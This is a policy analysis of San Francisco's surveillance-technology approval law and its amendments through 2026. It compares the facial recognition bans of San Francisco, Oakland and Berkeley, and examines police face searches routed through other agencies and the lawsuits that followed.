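San Francisco voters loosened the rules for the police in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. According to the Controller's Office, the measure was meant to reduce paperwork so that the police could use technology more efficiently. The police may now acquire a new technology and use it for up to a year before submitting a policy. After that, under the San Francisco Administrative Code, they may keep using it unless the Board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy.

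Proposition E's new default matters more than its one-year trial, though the trial is more visible. If the Board does nothing about a new technology, the police can now keep using it, whereas before they had to wait. To stop them, a majority of supervisors has to pass an ordinance, which the mayor can veto. The Board will also be judging equipment that officers have already bought and come to rely on, which is close to the situation the ACLU's 2014 guide warned about.

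The measure also took police drones and public safety cameras out of Chapter 19B. The chief of police now decides where the cameras go, after posting signs and holding a community meeting in the neighborhood, and the Board no longer votes on them in advance. The chief must report each year on crime near every camera before and after its installation, and on how often footage led to an arrest, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*. Those are better measures than the ones in many of the reports that the auditors read.

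The Board may be able to reverse the camera exemption more easily from January 1, 2027, when the votes needed to amend the camera rules drop from eight to a simple majority of six. Chapter 19B exempts the cameras only as long as the camera rules expressly provide for it, so six supervisors could then bring the cameras back under the approval procedure by deleting that provision, subject to the mayor's veto.

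Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City* that San Francisco had gone from a pioneer to "one of the most surveilled cities in the country". He blamed changes made over a few years, only some of which came from voters. The approval rules require supervisors to decide in public but still let them approve surveillance. In 2022 the Board voted 7–4 to let police watch live video from private cameras during investigations, in a 15-month program.

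### The December 2024 amendments

Nine months after Proposition E, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors shortened the procedure for departments other than the police. Peskin, who had written the original law, sponsored the changes, which passed 10–0. The ordinance's stated purpose is to reduce administrative burdens and clarify exceptions. Departments now write their own use policies, although COIT still holds a hearing on each new one. Amendments to existing policies go straight to the Board. Each department files one combined report every two years instead of a yearly report on each technology.

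Some of these were sensible administrative changes. The old rules required departments to send policies to the city attorney and the mayor in an order that did not match how the Board passes laws. A new exemption covers information that people voluntarily provide to get a city service, if the department neither shares it nor uses it for anything else. This might exempt systems like the library's.

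Departments also no longer have to report what a technology costs each year or which outside bodies received its data, though the public could have used both. Leaving out the recipients is the more serious omission. Gazetteer SF also described a San Francisco Standard investigation that found agencies outside California had accessed the police department's license plate data 1.6 million times. The amendments did add one useful item, a description of every policy violation with its date and location.

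The Board also deleted the deadline for policies on older equipment, which departments had missed by years. They may keep using that equipment until the Board acts. In place of the deadline, the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology (COIT) must report every six months how many technologies are still waiting. The reports make the backlog easier to see, but without a deadline departments have less reason to clear it. The changes took effect on January 19, 2025, according to COIT's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025), and COIT was still publishing the reports in March 2026.

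### Sorting technologies by risk

The Controller's auditors recommended a larger change, which was for the Board to amend the ordinance so that scrutiny would increase with the risk to privacy, as it does in San Jose. There, staff in the Digital Privacy Office consider what a technology is for, how sensitive its data are, and whether people know about it and consent. They can approve a low-risk use without a written plan. A medium-risk use needs a plan, which the office posts for public comment. Only high-risk uses require meetings with residents and a review by the City Council.

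The auditors argued that San Francisco was spending scarce staff time on devices such as people counters while exempting some of the riskiest tools. The point about staff time is strong, given that one employee was running the system. The exemptions are a separate problem because they resulted from state law and Proposition E, and sorting the remaining tools by risk would not end those exemptions. For law enforcement, the auditors also suggested keeping sensitive details confidential but still requiring policies and reports.

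San Jose's approach also has drawbacks that get little attention in the audit. It lets staff approve most uses without a vote by elected officials, whereas San Francisco's ordinance is based on the idea that elected officials should decide. It also depends on someone judging the risk correctly at the start, and a hurried reviewer might well have passed the library's printing system as harmless.

The Board rejected the recommendation. It replied that COIT had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for the sake of equity and consistency. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if every technology gets the same treatment, the city is not sorting them by risk. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested and said they would revisit it in a future audit covering the 2024 amendments.

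The City Administrator, who oversees COIT, accepted the other five recommendations and had already completed one by formally putting COIT in charge of guidance. COIT was to analyze alternative forms of oversight by June 1, 2026, publish rules or guidelines by July 1, and tell departments by September 30 how to write more informative reports. The City Administrator also promised to decide by June 1 whether COIT had enough staff. It is unclear whether COIT or the City Administrator met these dates. COIT amended the citywide drone policy on June 18, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026), an article critical of the city's growing use of drones. But that policy sets a standard only for drones, and departments still have to take their own drone policies to the Board.

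### Changes in 2026

On July 14, 2026, the Board voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that would have the Controller audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that the change was one of more than a hundred in a general cleanup of city codes, for which the city attorney's office and a Stanford lab had used AI to find redundant requirements. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were "crucial to honoring civil liberties". Myrna Melgar, who also voted no, agreed with the substance of the bill but thought it combined too many decisions in one vote. Draft minutes from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors show that members amended the text that day, so this was probably the first of the two votes an ordinance needs. The second vote is unconfirmed, so the five-year cycle may not be law.

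Lee Hepner, who helped write Chapter 19B as an aide to Peskin, told the San Francisco Public Press that five years between audits was too long (*Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*). By then, he argued, departments could have erased the relevant data and the time limit for a lawsuit could have passed. Annual audits were already proving difficult, since the auditors settled the scope of the last one in November 2023 and published it nearly two years later. That delay supports a somewhat longer cycle, but a five-year gap would leave residents relying on reports that the auditors had just found inadequate.

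In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed ending the payment of legal fees to people who sue under the ordinance and win. He called the law "absurdly detailed and onerous" and said it encouraged lawsuits over petty violations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. 48 Hills reported that he also asked 41 departments what compliance cost them, a fair question that the Controller's audit had not answered. EFF objected that his proposal would let city agencies break the law without financial consequences.

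EFF's argument is stronger. A plaintiff who loses gets no fees, so the clause does little to reward baseless suits. It may reward suits over small violations, but the city can avoid those by fixing the problem within 30 days. Without the fees, few residents could afford to sue for a court order that brings them no money. Dorsey's bill was still pending in July 2026.

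## The facial recognition bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition is a single sentence, with none of the reports, hearings and votes that slowed the rest of Chapter 19B. From July 1, 2019, no city department could "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. The part about information matters because an officer without the software can email a photograph to another agency and ask for a name.

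San Francisco's ban has no exception for emergencies. The city's Administrative Code lists the ban's exceptions, and the seven-day emergency rule for other surveillance technology is not among them. Austin, Texas, which passed its own ban in 2020, lets the city manager approve exceptions when there is an imminent threat, as MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post.

### Who is outside the ban

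San Francisco's ban applies only to city departments. Federal and state agencies, shops, landlords and private residents may still use facial recognition in the city, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out in 2019. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to restaurants and other businesses open to the public, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). San Francisco has not done the same. When three gay bars in the Castro installed scanners that collect customers' personal data, privacy groups objected, but 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* found no supervisor willing to reject the scanners, even with qualifications. The manufacturer says the scanners do not use facial recognition data, but the 2019 law would not apply to them even if they did.

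The San Francisco Board of Supervisors also exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and it let the District Attorney and the Sheriff exempt themselves. If the District Attorney does so, the office's investigators may run a face search that the police may not. The police would still break the law by asking for the result and using it.

### The phones in workers' pockets

Within months, city departments listing their surveillance technology, as the new law required, found that the ban had made many of their iPhones illegal because the phones could be unlocked with facial recognition. Lee Hepner, an aide to Supervisor Aaron Peskin, told Wired that the phones broke the law even with the feature turned off, in a report quoted in Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019).

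Two drafting choices had caused this. The definition of facial recognition covers verifying a person as well as identifying one, and face unlock is verification. The ban also forbids departments to "retain" the technology, so a department violated it by owning a phone with face unlock, even if no one used the feature.

Peskin sponsored the amendment, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed it 11–0 on December 10 and again on December 17, 2019. A department may now keep a device with manufacturer-installed facial recognition if it did not buy the device for that feature, it cannot delete the feature, nobody uses the feature, and the device's other functions are essential. Before buying such a device, the city must make similar findings in writing, including that no version without the feature is available. Each department that has such devices must certify its compliance every year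 and post the certificate online.

City workers could therefore keep their iPhones but had to unlock them with a passcode, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019). This is slightly absurd, since a worker who unlocks her own phone is not surveilling anyone. The Board could have avoided this by dropping verification from the definition, but then a department could have required a face scan from anyone who applied for a benefit or entered a building.

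The amendment also added wording that applies the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and to information obtained from it. Read literally, this might leave out an app on an officer's own phone, or a match that another agency's computer produced. The phone is the more plausible gap, because other parts of the section suggest that the ban covers outside matches. One exception protects departments that receive facial recognition results without asking for them, and another clause lets departments accept outsiders' surveillance data "except as restricted" by the ban. Neither would make much sense if outside results were allowed anyway.

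Under the same ordinance, residents can no longer get a court order over a violation that the city corrects within 30 days of being told about it. An earlier draft apparently let judges decide whether to award legal fees to a winning plaintiff, but the final text kept the award mandatory, a requirement that Supervisor Matt Dorsey has tried to repeal.

Since then, the ban has survived better than the approval rules. Its wording did not change in Proposition E or in the December 2024 amendments, which added a duty to report public complaints about departments receiving facial recognition results. Proposition E's exemption for police drones and public safety cameras leaves it unclear whether the ban still covers their footage. It probably does, because the ban applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B", and the exemption is one of those provisions.

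### Oakland and Berkeley

Somerville, Massachusetts, became the second American city with a ban in June 2019. Oakland's City Council voted unanimously for a ban in a first vote on July 16, according to ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019). The final vote was scheduled for September 17, according to SDM's *Oakland, Calif. Votes to Ban Facial Recognition* (2019). Bloomberg Law's *Berkeley Bans Government Face Recognition Use, Joining Other Cities* (2019) cited a city spokesman as saying that Berkeley's council voted unanimously for a ban on October 15, and counted Oakland among the cities that had already enacted one.

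Oakland and Berkeley had both passed laws in 2018 that required approval for surveillance technology, so their councils only had to remove facial recognition from the approval procedure and ban it.

Oakland council president Rebecca Kaplan sponsored the city's ban. In a June memo quoted by Smart Cities Dive, she wrote that the technology "runs the risk of making Oakland residents less safe" because a false match could lead to misuse of force or wrongful imprisonment. Oakland's police were not using facial recognition at the time, according to Packet Storm's *Oakland follows San Francisco's lead in banning facial recognition tech*. Law enforcement usually objected that the software would improve with time and oversight, according to KHSU (2019).

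Councilmembers Kate Harrison and Cheryl Davila sponsored Berkeley's ban. Their 2019 memo, *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, relied less on the technology's errors than Kaplan's did. They acknowledged that critics could dismiss the ACLU's test on members of Congress as a temporary engineering problem. Their main argument was that the Constitution requires a warrant to name the person or thing police want to search, and that a system that scans everyone cannot meet this requirement. They also expected people to avoid protests and public meetings if the city could identify everyone there. The warrant argument overstates the law, since courts do not require a warrant for everything police observe in public, but the memo explains well why live scanning differs from an ordinary camera. Harrison and Davila added, less persuasively, that the ban would help Berkeley's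 climate goals by saving computing power.

The council's Public Safety Committee endorsed the Berkeley ban without dissent in September. Police organizations and security companies were fighting such bans nationally and wrote to Congress that month asking for regulation instead, according to Security Today (2019).

Each city also has an advisory body that reviews surveillance proposals. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has a strong position early in the process because staff must go to its chair before seeking money for surveillance technology, according to Media Alliance's *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition* (2019). Berkeley's Police Review Commission has 30 days to comment on a use policy and cannot block it. A ban makes both bodies less important for facial recognition because it leaves them no proposals to review.

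### Influence or the same advocates

There is some evidence that San Francisco's ban led other cities to follow. The Berkeley memo cites the ban as a precedent and quotes its definition of facial recognition, which Berkeley then adopted word for word. Oakland's definition is also the same, judging by the passages that the Tenth Amendment Center quoted.

When the Board first approved the ban on May 14, the ACLU of Northern California said that Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville were already considering their own. Supporters of the San Francisco ban were also active in Oakland and Berkeley. Brian Hofer, who testified for the San Francisco bill, chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission and ran Secure Justice. Six days before the Board's first vote, he and the ACLU's Matt Cagle published an article supporting the San Francisco law, and Harrison and Davila used the article's argument in their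 Berkeley memo. Cagle also welcomed Oakland's vote in a post that Common Dreams (2019) reproduced. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy's role in the Oakland and Berkeley votes is less well documented than its work in San Francisco.

San Francisco's and Berkeley's approval laws probably both descend from the ACLU's model ordinance, although Harrison and Davila claimed that San Francisco had modeled its law on Berkeley's. The best explanation for the bans is also that advocates had prepared all three campaigns, and that San Francisco, by voting first, gave the other councils tested wording and some political cover.

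### How the three texts differ

| | San Francisco | Oakland | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Aaron Peskin | Rebecca Kaplan | Kate Harrison and Cheryl Davila |
| Council vote in 2019 | 10–1, May 21 | Unanimous, July 16 (first vote) | Unanimous, October 15 |
| Reviewing body | COIT | Privacy Advisory Commission | Police Review Commission |
| Forbidden acts | Obtain, retain, access, use | Acquire, obtain, retain, request, access, use | Obtain, retain, request, access, use |
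| Results from outside agencies | Forbidden if the department asked for them | Forbidden | Forbidden if the city asked for them |

The most useful difference is that Oakland and Berkeley also ban requests. An officer there breaks the law by asking another agency for a face search, whatever the result. San Francisco's list of banned acts does not include requests, so if a search finds nobody, a lawyer for the city could argue that the department never obtained any information. The better argument is that "no match" is information too, and that an officer who asks another agency to run a search is using facial recognition.

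Berkeley's ban may be looser than San Francisco's for detectives who receive a facial recognition match they didn't request. In San Francisco, a department may keep and use an unsolicited match if it logs the match in its report. Berkeley's general rule is stricter, requiring staff to destroy every copy and not use the information. But Berkeley's council also had before it a separate clause that exempts unsolicited evidence about a specific crime. That clause covers most of the matches police would care about and doesn't require anyone to log them.

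Berkeley's law, passed two months before San Francisco had to amend its own to address phones, exempts ordinary phones and tablets that have not been modified beyond the manufacturer's standard features. It therefore does not forbid employees to unlock them with their faces.

All three bans are worded more tightly than several elsewhere. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said the wording still let police get facial recognition results from others. One was Alameda, next to Oakland, where an official had testified that the city could draw on the FBI's software during a crime spree, as long as it was not paying for the software or directly seeking it.

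### Searches through other agencies

San Francisco's police have nevertheless used other agencies' software. The first known case became public in September 2020. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained* (2020), drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, explained that the department had put a surveillance camera photograph into a crime alert, asking neighboring agencies for help finding a suspect wanted for illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, ran the photograph through facial recognition software and sent back a name.

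The police said that they had not asked for the search and that several officers had recognized the suspect before the match arrived. A spokesman told The Markup that from then on officers could not act on a name that came from facial recognition. That promise went further than the ordinance, which lets the police use a match they did not request.

The department's later disclosures are more serious, because in these cases officers requested the searches. In an addendum to its annual surveillance report, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the Board about five requests from 2020 and 2021. Two officers had asked a fusion center (an intelligence-sharing office like NCRIC) for help with robbery, assault and stabbing cases. After a stabbing on June 10, 2021, one of them sent footage and photographs to the center on June 17, and then to the Daly City police on June 23. None of the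 five searches produced a match. The San Francisco Police Department (2024) repeated its account of the stabbing in a revised addendum the next March. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations, perhaps because it includes the gun case.

Evan Sernoffsky, a police spokesman, told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and Sernoffsky would not say whether the department had disciplined the officers. His admission makes it harder for the city to defend the requests by pointing out that the ban omits the word "request", or by claiming that it covers only the city's own devices.

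Five failed searches are few for a police department that investigates thousands of crimes, but it is harder to know how many matches arrived without an explicit request. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that officers commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other agencies, which could run facial recognition on the faces and reply with a name. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the department routinely did it beyond the cases it had disclosed.

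Boudin gave no count, so his claim about how common the practice was remains unproven. But the method he described would not require a conspiracy. Mike Sena, NCRIC's director, told The Markup that his center runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request, and that San Francisco's ban does not bind it. An officer who sends NCRIC a photograph of an unknown suspect can therefore expect a face search without asking for one. Before September 2020 the department could plausibly say it did not know this. Since then, it has been hard to call such a match "unsolicited". The Board could fix the problem by requiring every alert to state that San Francisco does not want facial recognition results.

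EFF asked the police for records about facial recognition and the department's relationship with NCRIC. The city's public records appeals body unanimously found that the department's inadequate response violated state and local law, and ordered it to search again.

Oakland and Berkeley have made no similar admissions, which is encouraging but weak evidence that their police have complied. San Francisco's breaches became public because of a criminal case and the department's own report, and officers elsewhere rarely record face searches in their paperwork. Oakland's record on other surveillance rules also gives some reason for caution. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it emerged in 2025 that police in both Oakland and San Francisco had shared license plate data with federal agencies, apparently in breach of state law. There is further reason for caution in Austin, where the ban, much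 like San Francisco's, covers information obtained from facial recognition. Austin officers still received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department, and some of these appear to have produced matches.

### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Secure Justice sued San Francisco and its police department in July 2024, after notifying the city of the alleged violations. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the suit alleges that the police failed 42 times to give the notice the law requires. It also accuses the department of outsourcing facial recognition to NCRIC and the Daly City police. Secure Justice says it confirmed this from documents it received in 2021. The Voice of San Francisco lists further claims, including that the police used unapproved technology and evaded the rules by borrowing other city agencies' equipment.

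The facial recognition claim starts out strong because the department has admitted the requests. Dorsey's complaint that the suits concern "bogus alleged violations" does not fit this claim. It is less clear what a judge could do, since the known searches ended years ago and the ordinance provides no damages. The city might say that it has dealt with the problem by investigating the officers. Secure Justice alleges that the city never corrected the violations after receiving notice, and would probably need to persuade the court that the practice could continue.

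Hofer made a broader claim in a statement published in Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban*, saying the violations called into question "the integrity of any case" the police had sent to prosecutors since the summer of 2019. He said cases might be dismissed for *Brady* violations, meaning the prosecution's failure to disclose evidence that favors the defendant. The published facts do not support a claim that broad, since none of the five requested searches identified anyone. His concern would be justified if the police had undisclosed matches, and the lawsuit may be the best chance of finding out whether they did.

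Plaintiffs have not had much success under the ordinance so far. EFF and the ACLU sued in 2020 over the police's use of a business district's cameras during the George Floyd protests, and lost in the trial court and on appeal. The Secure Justice case was still going on in the fall of 2025, and in mid-2026 Hofer told 48 Hills that his group was "presently litigating" over the ban. No known ruling has decided whether the police broke the ban.
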